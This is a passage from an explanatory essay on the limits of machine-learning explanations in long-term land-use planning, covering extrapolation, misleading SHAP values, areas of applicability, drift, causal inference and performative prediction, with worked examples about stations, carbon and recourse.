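The line's prediction of 200 is right only if the relation continues unchanged. If the real outcome levels off at 60 once 30 points of land have changed, the forest's prediction is 40 too low and the line's is 140 too high. No test on changes of up to 10 points could have shown which model would be closer.

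### Project Resilience and the choice of a model

*Discovering effective policies for land-use planning with neuroevolution* (Young, Francon and colleagues, 2025) describes a global land-use tool whose designers faced this choice. The tool recommends how to divide land between crops, pasture, forest and other vegetation to reduce carbon emissions while changing as little land as possible. It belongs to Project Resilience, a non-profit project hosted by the ITU, a United Nations agency. It works on grid cells a quarter of a degree wide, or about 28 kilometres at the equator. It leaves fixed any vegetation that people have never disturbed and all urban land, so it cannot recommend that a city expand or shrink. The study is still relevant to city plans because its method would raise the same problem in any system that searches for good policies.

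The records of land-use change go back to 1850. A simulation called BLUE calculates how much carbon each change releases or absorbs, using assumed carbon contents for each type of vegetation and soil. BLUE is too slow to score every policy in a search, so Young and colleagues trained a faster model to approximate it. They then created 100 small neural networks to serve as policies. Each network takes a cell's location and present land use and returns a new division of the land. The fast model scored the policies, and the search combined and altered the better ones over 100 generations.

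They tried three types of fast model: a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network. They tested all of them on the years 2012 to 2021, after training them on earlier years from one region or from the whole world. This table gives the average error worldwide, in tonnes of carbon per hectare:

| Region of the training data | Linear regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
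| Western Europe | 0.206 | 0.218 | 0.334 |
| South America | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.399 |
| United States | 0.073 | 0.094 | 0.150 |
| Whole world | 0.074 | 0.045 | 0.050 |

The forest trained on the whole world was the best model by this test. But the search often proposes much larger changes than the historical data contain, so Young and colleagues also ran the three global models on artificial cases in which all of a cell's land changes from one use to another. They averaged the results over 24,204 combinations of place and year. The forest predicted small amounts of carbon for every conversion, much as in the toy example. The regression and the network predicted larger amounts, similar to each other. The researchers chose the network because it extrapolated.

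Young and colleagues had a good reason to reject the random forest, since a search that proposes large changes cannot use a model that assigns them all small effects. But the random forest's failure does not show that the network's values are right, and the test on 2012 to 2021 could not show it either, because large conversions are rare or absent in the data. The researchers report that all three models mostly agreed on whether a conversion releases or absorbs carbon. The models also ranked the conversions similarly, with forest best for the climate and crops worst, and BLUE generally gave the same ranking. The researchers take this consistency as a sign that the results are reliable.

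The agreement with BLUE supports the direction of the effects. But the search also needs their size, because it weighs the carbon gained against the land changed, and the evidence for size is much weaker. The network's values resembled only those of the regression, which had the largest error of the three global models. They were similar partly because the researchers connected the network's inputs directly to its output, so that it could use the linear relation more easily. All three models were also trained on BLUE's results, so they would share any error in BLUE. The agreement between the network and the regression is therefore weak evidence, since two models that both extend a nearly straight line will agree even if the real relation bends.

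The table gives another reason for caution, because whenever the researchers trained the models on a single region, the network had the largest worldwide error and the regression the smallest. The policy search involves a different kind of extrapolation, since the final network was trained on data from the whole world. The network and the forest also used coordinates as inputs and the regression did not, which probably put them at a disadvantage in new regions. Still, the results do not fit the general claim that neural networks extrapolate well.

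The network got the size of some changes wrong. The researchers had it predict what would happen if all land became cropland, then compared the resulting map with BLUE's estimates of the carbon stored in each place. The broad pattern matched, but the network wrongly predicted large carbon releases from the Great Victoria Desert, north-eastern Siberia and northern Africa. Those regions are mostly undisturbed vegetation, which the system does not change, so the errors need not affect its recommendations. However, the errors occurred for complete conversions, the cases for which the researchers preferred the network.

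The benefits of the recommended policies depend on cases unlike the training data. One policy changes 19.7 per cent of the land on average and absorbs a predicted 18 tonnes of carbon per hectare, compared with 14 tonnes for a simple rule that changes 19.8 per cent. Yet the policy both changed less land and absorbed more carbon than the rule in only one of 24,204 test cells. Its overall advantage came from a few very large changes in places where the model predicted the greatest effect. A search like this also tends to favour policies whose benefits the model overestimates, because overestimates raise their scores.

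Running BLUE on a sample of the conversions in the final policies would check the model's predictions directly. BLUE is too slow for the search, but a sample would need far fewer runs. Eshraghi and colleagues checked their park designs this way. A growth model has no such simulation to check it against, so a city that wants to know the effects of an expansion far larger than any in its past has to look for other cities that have tried one.

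### Explanations that use impossible places

Extrapolation can also distort the explanation of a model even when analysts use it only for places like those in its training data. When features are correlated, shuffling one of them among the cells, as in the Lucknow test, creates combinations that never occur. In Hooker and Mentch's example, shuffling the data for a medical model that includes both sex and pregnancy would produce pregnant men.

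To find out how much this matters, Hooker and Mentch generated data from a known formula with ten features. The first five had equal influence on the outcome, and the first two were strongly correlated. They then ranked the features by shuffling them one at a time. For a linear model, the five correctly ranked as equal. For random forests and neural networks, the two correlated features ranked above the other three, and often above a feature with 20 per cent more influence.

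A simpler case shows how this happens in a random forest. Suppose the outcome depends only on the first of two features, but the two nearly always rise and fall together, and no training case has a high first feature and a low second one. Given such a case, some trees return the average of cases where both features are high, and others return the average of cases where both are low. The forest's prediction therefore changes with the second feature, although the outcome does not depend on it. Neural networks have a different problem. When 100 networks were trained on data of this kind, their predictions differed more the further a case was from the training cases.

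This is another reason to doubt the high rank of population density in Lucknow. Some of the drop in accuracy after shuffling may come from predictions for places that could not exist, such as a city centre as empty as remote farmland.

SHAP values that average over all cells have the same weakness. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found an extreme case in a well-known dataset of house values around Boston. Of the three models they kept, a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features did best on test data, with an R² of 0.92. This model valued one house at $6,000, but the SHAP value for the local tax rate was $448,000. The method computed that value by averaging predictions for altered versions of the house, including a prediction of about −$1 million. The SHAP values for highway access went as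 low as about −$400,000, and a planner would at least notice that something was wrong with numbers this extreme.

In the same study, the effect on SHAP values was small for the neural network and the random forest. A forest can return only averages of outcomes from its training data, so its predictions for impossible houses still look like ordinary prices. A SHAP value partly based on those predictions can therefore look reasonable, which makes errors harder to notice.

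Researchers have proposed several remedies, all of which take extra work. One is to replace a feature's value only with values that occur in otherwise similar cells. This requires a second model of how the features depend on each other, which is hard to build when there are many features. Borgonovo and colleagues offer a version that provably works well if the dependence has a particular mathematical form. It reduced the importance of one feature of the Boston regression from about 220 to 0.72. Another remedy is to retrain the model without the feature, as in Remove and Retrain, or with its values shuffled. Hooker and Mentch retrained with shuffled values for a forest that predicts hourly bicycle hire, and found that temperature, which had ranked high under the standard method, became quite unimportant. But the model has to be retrained for every feature. With either remedy, correlated features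 such as roads and street lighting can both receive low scores, so the analyst also has to test them together.

Other methods, such as LIME and plots that change a feature only in small steps from its real value, can stay close to the actual cells. Hooker and Mentch note that purely local methods may miss a threshold further from the real value, such as a distance beyond which builders lose interest in a site.

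Planners face a more basic difficulty, because the remedies keep the model away from combinations that do not exist, and a plan often aims to create such combinations, for example dense housing without parking or a well-served district far from a main road. Restricting the explanation to existing places makes its numbers more trustworthy but leaves out the ones the planner wanted for such a plan.

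### Mapping where the test score applies

Meyer and Pebesma propose a way to find out which forecasts lie too far from the training data. For every new cell *k*, the analyst finds the most similar training cell and divides its distance from *k* by the average distance between training cells:

*d*ₖ = min over *i* of √ Σⱼ ( *w*ⱼ (*x*ₖⱼ − *x*ᵢⱼ) / σⱼ )²

*DI*ₖ = *d*ₖ / *d̄*

In the first line, *x*ₖⱼ is the value of feature *j* in the new cell and *x*ᵢⱼ is its value in training cell *i*. Dividing by the feature's standard deviation σⱼ puts metres and percentages on the same scale, and the weight *w*ⱼ is the feature's importance in the model. *DI* is the dissimilarity index, and *d̄* is the average distance between all pairs of training cells. The index is 0 when the new cell exactly matches a training cell, and above 1 when the new cell is further from its closest training cell than training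 cells are from each other on average.

The analyst then sets a threshold using the training data. Cross-validation splits the training cells into groups that take turns as test data, so the analyst computes each training cell's index from its distance to the nearest cell in a different group. The threshold is the largest of these values, excluding any that exceed the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range. New cells at or below the threshold form the area of applicability, where the cross-validation error should hold on average.

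In the toy example, the average distance between training cases is about 3.3 points, and a change of 100 points is 90 points from the nearest training case, so the index is about 27. With closely spaced training cases, the threshold would be far below 1, so the method would clearly flag the forecast that looked ordinary in the table of SHAP values.

Meyer and Pebesma tested the idea on an invented environmental variable whose true value they knew everywhere in Europe. In one example from their 2020 preprint, which used a slightly different threshold, they trained a random forest on 50 randomly chosen locations. The cross-validation error was 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it, where the predictions had almost no correlation with the true values. The example favours the method because the invented variable was a clear function of the available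 features and lack of similar data was the main source of error. Meyer and Pebesma expect the index to be less closely related to the error when the features predict the outcome poorly, as they did in Lucknow.

The boundary also depends on the analyst's choices. In another simulation, a random split gave an error of 0.021 and a small area of applicability, while holding back whole clusters of points gave an error of 0.039 and a much larger area. Both errors were close to the truth within their own areas, so reporting the lower error with the larger area would be misleading. Replacing road distance with its logarithm would leave a random forest's predictions unchanged but could move the boundary. Changing the measure of variable importance could also move it. The preprint used shuffling, which has the weaknesses described above, while *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered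 spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) used a score that the training software computes for its trees.

A single unusual training cell can also bring a whole type of place inside the boundary. If one village in the region had a tram, fields near a future tram stop might count as familiar because of that village alone. *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts how many training points lie within the threshold distance of each new point. In the paper's simulations, predictions were generally more accurate where this number was higher.

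If no place in the training data had a tram, there would be no column for trams, and the index could not detect the most important change in the plan. The same applies to a change in tax law or in the way people work. The method also needs future values for all the features, so an analyst mapping the area of applicability for 2050 must first assume that year's population, roads and buildings. Nor can the method detect drift. A field that matches a training field from 2015 has an index of 0, even if builders in 2050 behave quite differently.

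Such a map can still be very useful to a planning office. If half of the proposed growth areas lie outside the boundary, the council knows that the published accuracy does not apply to them. The forecasts for those areas may be correct anyway, either by luck or because the relation the model learned also holds there.

### Drift and the record of past forecasts

Eigenbrod, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Causal machine learning methods for understanding land use and land cover change*, expect the importance of different drivers of land-use change to shift over time, especially as climate change affects both nature and the economy. They also note that some past changes are irreversible and limit what can happen later. They consider ordinary machine learning poorly suited to predicting land use when conditions change, because it relies on correlations. Their article came out of two expert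 workshops and does not measure how fast the drivers' importance shifts, so it gives planners reason to expect shifts but no rate to use in a forecast. A plan may also cause some of these shifts by changing what builders and residents do.

Adding the year to a model's inputs does not make it reliable for futures unlike its training data. The random forest in the Project Resilience study had the year as an input, but its training data ended in 2011, so its decision trees treat every later year as if it were 2011. A neural network can continue a trend beyond the last year of data, but nothing in the data shows that the trend will last.

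That study's carbon figures also rest on an assumption about the future, because BLUE credits each change in land use with all the carbon it will release or absorb over the following decades. Young and colleagues acknowledge that the carbon contents BLUE assumes reflect the recent past and leave out fires, droughts and the effects of a warmer climate on plant growth. A forest that burns in 2045 will not keep the carbon that BLUE credited to it in 2020. The test on the years 2012 to 2021 cannot reveal this problem, because the correct answers for the test also came from BLUE. An error of 0.045 or 0.050 tonnes per hectare therefore measures how closely a model imitates BLUE, but gives little indication of how much carbon the land will hold.

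The most direct evidence about long-range forecasts comes from comparing old forecasts with what happened. In a 2005 paper, Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl did this for 210 road and rail projects in 14 countries. Nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high, and on average they overestimated passenger numbers by 106 per cent. For half of the road projects, actual traffic differed from the forecast by more than 20 per cent. Forecasts had not become more accurate over the thirty years the study covered.

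These forecasts came from conventional transport models, and some forecasters may have exaggerated demand to get a project approved, so the errors do not all come from drift or extrapolation. But the comparison used first-year traffic, a much shorter horizon than that of a growth plan. The Lucknow models missed most of the change when forecasting only ten years ahead. Thirty-year forecasts are unlikely to do better, so a council relying on one to commit farmland would do well to consider several possible futures.

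A planning office that has kept the forecasts behind its earlier plans can make the same comparison for its own region. For example, it could score a 1996 forecast for 2026 against today's map, alongside the simple predictions "no change" and "even spread from the edge". Since 1996 there have been new roads, recessions and changes in working life that nobody included in the model, so the council would learn more about the third claim from this test than from any explanation of the new model.

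## Whether changing an important feature would change the outcome

The fourth claim is that changing the features named in the explanation would change the outcome. This can be false even if the SHAP values describe the growth model correctly, the model predicted the last decade well, and the fields in the plan resemble fields in the training data. For example, road distance can help a model predict where developers will build even if a new road would not lead to any new houses.

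### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions need only a forecast. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work needs to know only how likely rain is, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Someone who faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain, which a weather forecast can't show.

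They express the difference in a formula. Let *X*₀ be the decision, *Y* the outcome, and π the payoff, which depends on both:

dπ/d*X*₀ = ∂π/∂*X*₀ + (∂π/∂*Y*) × (∂*Y*/∂*X*₀)

The first term is the change in payoff from the decision if the outcome stays the same. This term depends on *Y*, since an umbrella is worth more in heavier rain, and the decision-maker therefore has to predict *Y*. The second term is the value of a change in the outcome multiplied by the change that the decision causes. An umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so ∂*Y*/∂*X*₀ is zero and only the first term remains. A rain dance has no value apart from the rain, so ∂π/∂*X*₀ is zero and only the second term remains.

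Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement in the United States. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies soon afterwards gains nothing from it. The researchers trained a model on insurance claims to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery. About 44 per cent of the riskiest 1 per cent died in that period, according to the paper's table (the text gives 56 per cent), compared with about 4 per cent of all patients. A doctor can use this forecast without knowing why the model rates a patient as high-risk. The researchers still had to leave out deaths in the first month, because the operation itself may have caused some of them.

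Planning decisions range from one kind to the other:

| Decision | Outcome that matters | Does the decision change that outcome? | What the planner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large to make a storm drain | Rainfall | No | A forecast |
| Which fields to survey first for rare species | Where builders will apply to build | Hardly | A forecast |
| Whether to reserve land for a school | Number of children nearby | A little, as a school can attract families | Mostly a forecast |
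| Whether to widen a road | Traffic | Yes, as a wider road can attract drivers | A forecast and a causal effect |
| Where to draw the growth boundary | Where people build | Yes | A forecast and a causal effect |
| Whether to build a station to attract housing | Houses built | Only if stations attract housing | A causal effect |

For the storm drain, only low prediction error matters, so an explanation adds little. Few decisions in a long-term plan are like that, because a plan is meant to change where people live and build. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that methods tuned to predict accurately give few useful guarantees about the coefficients, which a planner would need to estimate the effect of a road.

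Even a decision near the top of the table may depend on an unstated causal claim. *Reimagining the machine learning life cycle to improve educational outcomes of students* objects that the framework does not explicitly cover the step from a prediction to an intervention. A forecast can identify the districts that will run short of school places, but it is useful only if the council knows what would relieve the shortage.

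### A station that predicts growth without causing it

Suppose half of a region's districts have easily accessible land, on a flat valley floor for example. An accessible district has a 0.6 chance of growing over ten years and any other district has a 0.1 chance. Railway companies also prefer accessible land, so 80 per cent of the accessible districts have a station, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The stations themselves have no effect on growth. Out of 100 districts, we would then expect these numbers:

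| Type of district | Districts | Districts that grow |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible, with a station | 40 | 24 |
| Accessible, without a station | 10 | 6 |
| Not accessible, with a station | 10 | 1 |
| Not accessible, without a station | 40 | 4 |

Half of the 50 districts with a station grow, and a fifth of the 50 without one do. A model whose only input is whether a district has a station therefore predicts 0.5 for districts with one and 0.2 for the rest. These forecasts are right on average, and would still be in a test on new districts of the same kind. The average prediction is 0.35, so the SHAP value of having a station is +0.15. For a district without a station, a counterfactual explanation would be that its score would have been 0.5 with one. Both explanations describe the model correctly.

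Now the region builds stations in the other 50 districts. The model predicts growth in 50 of the 100 districts, up from 35. But accessibility hasn't changed, so 35 districts grow, as they would have without the new stations. In the 50 districts with new stations, the model predicts that 25 will grow, but only 10 do.

Accessibility is a confounder here, meaning it influences both the feature and the outcome. If the analysts had included it as an input, the model could have learned that stations make no difference once accessibility is known. The explanation of the smaller model would not have shown them that they needed to add it.

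The opposite error is also possible. Suppose that each station does raise the chance of growth by 0.3, but that the government puts stations in 80 per cent of the inaccessible districts, where growth is weak, and only 20 per cent of the accessible ones. With a station, the average chance of growth is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. Without one, it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The model predicts 0.5 for every district and the SHAP value of a station is zero, so a planner might cancel a programme that works.

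LIME and SHAP explain how far a prediction lies from its baseline. As *CAS* (2026) points out, someone who wants to act needs a causal effect instead, the average difference in the outcome *Y* between taking action *a*₁ and taking action *a*₀ in cases with features *x*:

E[ *Y*(*a*₁) − *Y*(*a*₀) | *X* = *x* ]

In the first station example, the prediction is 0.15 above the baseline and the causal effect is zero. In the second, the prediction equals the baseline and the causal effect is 0.3.

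An existing policy can also create a misleading relation between a feature and an outcome. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. They were less likely to die because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to send them home would have endangered them. Something similar could happen with farmland. If a region has long protected its best soils, a growth model will learn that builders rarely develop them, and good soil will lower a field's score. A council might then conclude that these fields need no protection, although the protection is the reason for the low score.

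### Causal conclusions in urban studies

The same objection applies to the traffic study that recommended better access to transit because stop density ranked above the mix of land uses as a predictor of ridership. Transit agencies put stops where they expect passengers, so stop density would predict ridership well even if adding a stop attracted nobody. More stops may well raise ridership, but the ranking is weak evidence that they do.

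Molnár and colleagues identify a possible confounder in their Paris results. People near many shops and services use cars less, but the city also restricts car use, and these restrictions may explain part of the pattern. They avoid causal wording even for minor results. For instance, their model predicts shorter trips where incomes are more unequal, but they tell readers not to treat this relationship as causal.

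*Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* is harder to classify. It predicts how far each of 83,359 small areas in the United States falls short of the national median for internet subscriptions. It separates prediction from causation, but it also adapts a medical approach that uses SHAP to identify "modifiable risk factors". A factor is worth modifying only if it is a cause. The study groups areas by their SHAP values and calls one group of about 21,000 areas "Affordability-Limited Severe". An official could reasonably take that name to mean that cheaper subscriptions would help, but the SHAP values do not show this. The groups are also uncertain, because a second clustering method assigned the areas quite differently.

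The highest-ranked feature in the study was the product of income and education, which the researcher had constructed from two other columns. When the researcher removed all 14 constructed features and retrained the model, its R² stayed at 0.53, but income now ranked first and the share of adults without a high-school diploma ranked second. Someone using the ranking to look for the most promising policy would have found a different feature at the top, although nothing about the country had changed.

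The model's forecasts are easier to defend as a guide to where officials should investigate first. The tenth of areas that the model ranked worst contained 38.0 per cent of the national shortfall, compared with 35.2 per cent for a simple ranking by income. Choosing where to investigate is similar to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because an investigation hardly changes how many people subscribe, just as an umbrella doesn't change whether it rains. To choose between a subsidy and a new cable, however, officials need to know how each would affect subscriptions.

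Three studies cannot show how common each kind of wording is.

### When a partial dependence plot shows a causal effect

Under some conditions, a causal reading of an explanation is correct. Zhao and Hastie derive such conditions for the partial dependence plot, a common post-hoc explanation that shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To compute a point on the plot, the analyst sets the feature *S* to a value *s* in every row of the data, leaves the other features *C* as they are, runs the model *g* and averages the results:

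partial dependence at *s* = average over all rows of *g*(*s*, *C*)

They noticed that this is the same calculation as a formula in causal inference, the back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993:

E[ *Y* | do(*S* = *s*) ] = average over all rows of E[ *Y* | *S* = *s*, *C* ]

The left side is the average outcome if someone set *S* to *s* everywhere. This can differ from the average outcome where *S* already equals *s*, and "do" marks the difference. A good model *g* approximates the expected outcome for given features, so the right sides of the two formulas nearly match.

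Pearl's formula gives the causal effect only if the other features meet two conditions. None of them may be an effect of *S*, and together they must account for every common cause of *S* and the outcome. Both conditions hold in the first station example when the model includes accessibility. The partial dependence is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 with or without a station, so the plot is flat and correctly shows no effect. When the model omits accessibility, the second condition fails, and the plot rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

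Analysts sometimes include every column they have to be safe, but this can violate the first condition. Suppose stations raise land prices and the model includes land price as an input. Among districts with equal prices, those with a station probably have some disadvantage that kept the price down. The model could then make stations look harmful to growth.

Zhao and Hastie examined house prices in 506 areas around Boston. In the raw data, houses cost more further from the main employment centres. When they varied the distance in a random forest and held the other features fixed, predicted prices were higher close to the centres, though the difference was substantial only at very short distances. Both patterns may be correct. Crime and other drawbacks may have lowered prices in central areas, even though people would pay more to live centrally if everything else were equal. A planner therefore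 has to decide whether she wants the total effect of distance, including its effects through other features, or only the direct effect.

*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show a feature's direct effect on the model's output, meaning the effect when all other features keep their present values. It proposes another plot for the total effect, and this plot requires a causal model of how the features influence one another. Both plots describe the model's output, so they show what would happen in a city only if the model has captured the causal relations there.

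In all three Boston models, predicted house prices stayed much the same as air pollution increased until it reached a fairly high level, then fell. The researchers assumed that pollution does not influence any other feature in the data, and they acknowledge that such assumptions rest on their own judgement. They leave open whether the fall is causal or due to a missing confounder. They think plots like these can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace an experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

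*CAS* lists further conditions for estimating a causal effect, and most of them are hard to meet in long-term planning. The action has to be well defined, but "a station" could be a tram stop or an intercity terminal. There must be similar districts with and without a station for the analyst to compare. The analyst also has to specify how districts affect one another, because a station that attracts houses from the next district may add nothing to the region's total.

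### Causal versions of SHAP

SHAP also has a causal interpretation, but researchers disagree about which system it should describe. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat a model's inputs as causes of its output. They distinguish a real feature of a district, such as its station, from the number someone types into the computer. Changing that number from 1 to 0 leaves the other inputs as they were, so missing features should be filled in by averaging over all cells, regardless of which values usually occur together. They state that they are not discussing causal relations outside the computer.

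Some software and papers call the result "interventional SHAP", a name that could easily mislead a planner because the intervention only changes values in a data file. Sarpong and Commey note that the method supports causal reasoning only if we assume that people can change each feature independently of the rest.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, object that this approach ignores the effects a feature has through other features. They tested their alternative on a model of daily bicycle hire in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 hires. The averaging approach explains both predictions in nearly the same way, mainly by the temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Their version estimates how the weather would change if somebody set the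 season, so season receives credit for its effect on temperature. It can also divide each feature's contribution into direct and indirect parts.

To compute causal Shapley values, the analyst has to supply at least a partial order of causes, such as season before weather. Heskes and colleagues construct four causal diagrams that all fit the same feature data but have different correct attributions, so the analyst could not use such data to choose between them, however much was collected.

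The station example shows the same dependence. Take an accessible district with a station, and a model that has both features as inputs and predicts 0.6 for accessible districts and 0.1 for others:

| Kind of SHAP value | Station | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all districts | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average over similar districts | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| Causal, if accessible land attracts stations | 0 | 0.25 |
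| Causal, if stations make land accessible | 0.075 | 0.175 |

The last row is wrong in this example because we decided that stations have no effect. In a real region, a station would probably also make land more accessible, so an analyst would have good reason to draw the arrow from the station to accessibility, or in both directions. The value for the station depends on that choice.

All of these methods explain the prediction. If the model has no data on accessibility, every kind of SHAP value in the table is 0.15 for the station, since there is no other feature to which part of the effect could be attributed. The method from Heskes and colleagues better accounts for how features in the data influence one another, but it cannot correct for a confounder that is missing from the data and has distorted the model.

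A causal Shapley value of zero does not prove that a feature has no effect either. *Null importance* (2026) shows that a feature's contributions to different coalitions can still cancel out, as they did for the road in Létoffé and colleagues' example.

### From a counterfactual explanation to an action

Counterfactual explanations look more like advice, since they name a change that would have led to a different result. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that these explanations give the feature values a person would need but not the actions that would produce them. In one of their examples, a bank grants a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times her savings reaches $225,000. She earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000, which gives $200,000. A counterfactual search would suggest a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people in her position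 save 30 per cent of their salary, a $10,000 rise would also add $3,000 to her savings. She would then reach the threshold, since 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, with a much smaller rise than the $25,000 in the counterfactual explanation.

The advice in a counterfactual explanation can also fail altogether. It might recommend growing rice at a higher altitude, but if every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by one degree, the cooler air might cancel the benefit and leave the predicted yield unchanged. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing only the features a counterfactual names is guaranteed to produce the case it describes only if those features do not influence any others.

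In land use, changing one feature nearly always changes others. In the toy model from earlier, a counterfactual explanation would be that a field with neither a road nor a sewer needs both to score above 0.5. But if the water company always lays a sewer along a new road, the council only has to build the road.

Considering actions and their consequences instead of changes to features fixes this problem, but the target is still the model's prediction. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. If a visitor with a cough took cough drops, the model would be more likely to let her in, but she would be just as infectious. They distinguish acceptance, a change in the decision, from improvement, a change in the real condition, and argue that advice should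 aim for improvement.

The researchers compared three kinds of advice on four artificial or partly artificial datasets, with 200 people in each of ten runs. Standard counterfactual explanations and the method of Karimi and colleagues both aim to get a person accepted by the model. The new method recommends only actions that affect causes of the real outcome. Where the data contained symptoms or other signs that people could alter, the first two methods got people accepted but improved the real outcome for almost no one. In a dataset on programming skill, they recommended only changes to people's profiles on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, such as adding more contributions. The new method recommended getting a degree or work experience. That advice was harder to follow, but people who followed it became better programmers, and other models trained on the same data usually accepted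 them too.

König and colleagues gave the new method correct causal knowledge, which real advisers rarely have. Their experiment therefore shows how useful such knowledge is, but not how to get it. They state that guiding action is impossible without any causal knowledge.

In a growth model, street lighting could be like the cough drops, a feature that helps predict the outcome without causing it. If every road in the training data has lights and the model uses the lighting column, a counterfactual explanation for an unlit field will show that adding street lights would raise its score. The council could install them and the score would rise, but builders would have no more reason to build there.

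The explanation can still be useful. König and colleagues distinguish between advising people and helping them contest a decision. An explanation used to contest a decision has to reflect what the model does, including its flaws. A landowner who learns that the lack of street lights lowered her field's score has no reason to install them, but she has a good argument against the forecast.

### When the policy changes the relation

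Correctly identifying a cause is not enough to predict a policy's effect if the policy changes how strongly that cause works. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made this criticism, now called the Lucas critique, of the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. The relations in such models partly reflect how people respond to current policy and what they expect from it. If the policy changes, people change their behaviour, and the old relations may no longer hold.

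Suppose a city's zoning has allowed flats on 100 plots per decade, and builders have put up flats on 60 of them. No other plots get flats, so a model estimates that permission raises the chance of flats from 0 to 0.6. This relation is causal, since nobody may build flats without permission. A new plan allows flats on 1,000 plots, and the model predicts 600 new blocks of flats.

That forecast assumes that owners will act as they did before. In the past, owners built at once because permission was scarce and expired after a few years. Under the new plan, permission is common and permanent, so they can wait for a better price. Demand may also be too low. If the region can fill only 200 new blocks in a decade, at most 20 per cent of the plots will get one. Even a perfect experiment that gave permission to a few randomly chosen plots under the old rules would have found an effect of about 0.6,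 which is three times too high for the new plan. The plan itself causes this shift, unlike drift that would happen under any plan.

A forecast can also affect the outcome without any change in the rules, which researchers call performative prediction. Suppose the fields east and west of the city are equally suitable for housing, and the city can afford only one trunk sewer. Fields near the sewer will have a 0.6 chance of development and the others 0.2. If the model predicts 0.6 for the east and 0.2 for the west, the city lays the sewer in the east and the forecast comes true. If the model had predicted the opposite, the city would have laid the sewer in the west, and that forecast would have come true too.

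Retraining the model on the new data would give the same predictions. Researchers call such a model performatively stable, because it remains the best model for the data that result from its use. After thirty years, the city's planners could have an almost perfect forecast and still have no evidence that the east was the better place to build. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes the same danger in medicine. It recommends that developers focus less on predictive performance and more on how a model changes treatment and what happens to patients. In a city, a forecast of low growth could lead the council to withhold a bus line from a poor district, and the district's decline would then appear to confirm the forecast.

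Using a forecast to set policy can also make the forecast less accurate. If a region gives infrastructure money to districts with high predicted growth, and the number of planning applications is an important input, landowners have a reason to submit applications for houses they never intend to build. Applications then stop predicting growth, and the retrained model gives them less weight.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) analyses when advice remains valid after people act on it. In its example, a company's model favours job applicants who are active on GitHub, and rejected applicants learn that they should contribute more. Some use tools that generate contributions automatically. If enough people do this, the retrained model ignores GitHub activity and rejects those who followed the advice. A master's degree would probably still count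 in an applicant's favour, because studying for it makes people better at the job.

König and colleagues prove that advice remains valid if knowing which action a person took would not improve a prediction made from their new features. Advice can fail this test if it changes effects of the outcome, as GitHub activity is an effect of skill, or if such effects influence who gets which advice. They therefore caution against standard counterfactual explanations and recommend advice that changes only causes. This would help with the planning applications but not with the flats, because permission to build is already a cause, and its effect depends on how much of it the city grants.

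### Causal machine learning for land use

Researchers have also developed machine-learning methods that estimate causal effects directly. Eigenbrod and colleagues review three kinds for land-use change and consider them promising, although land-use researchers have hardly used them.

Causal discovery searches the data for possible causal diagrams. Usually several diagrams fit equally well, and the analyst needs outside knowledge, such as which event came first, to choose among them. In the station example, the data fit both "accessible land attracts stations" and "stations make land accessible". Where experts already know the likely causal paths, Eigenbrod and colleagues recommend using that knowledge instead of an algorithm. They still consider causal discovery useful for reducing a long list of variables to a manageable number.

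Double machine learning estimates the effect of one treatment when there are many possible confounders. One model predicts the outcome from the confounders, and another predicts the treatment from them. The analyst then compares the errors of the two models. If districts that have a station despite a low predicted chance of one also grow more than predicted, this suggests that stations promote growth. To avoid fitting noise, the analyst trains the models on one part of the data, compares errors on another part, and then swaps the parts. In the first station example, the method would correctly find no effect if accessibility were included as a confounder, but would estimate that a station raises the chance of growth by 0.3 if accessibility were missing from the data.

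Causal forests estimate how an effect varies from place to place. This matters because the same policy can work well in one region and fail in another. Eigenbrod and colleagues point out that commercial agriculture drives most deforestation in South America, while small-scale shifting cultivation is often the main cause in Africa. Researchers have used causal forests in Flanders to study where crop rotation and greater crop diversity affect yields. A city could use one to estimate where a new station would attract the most housing, if its data include the confounders.

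No method can adjust for confounders that nobody measured, and land use adds further difficulties. Eigenbrod and colleagues illustrate some of them with protected forests. People are less likely to clear remote forests even without protection, so a fair comparison has to match protected forests with unprotected ones that are equally remote. The land's future value for farming affects both whether a government protects a forest and whether the protection works. Protecting one forest may also move the clearing to another. Growth boundaries could have the same side effect if builders move to the next town.

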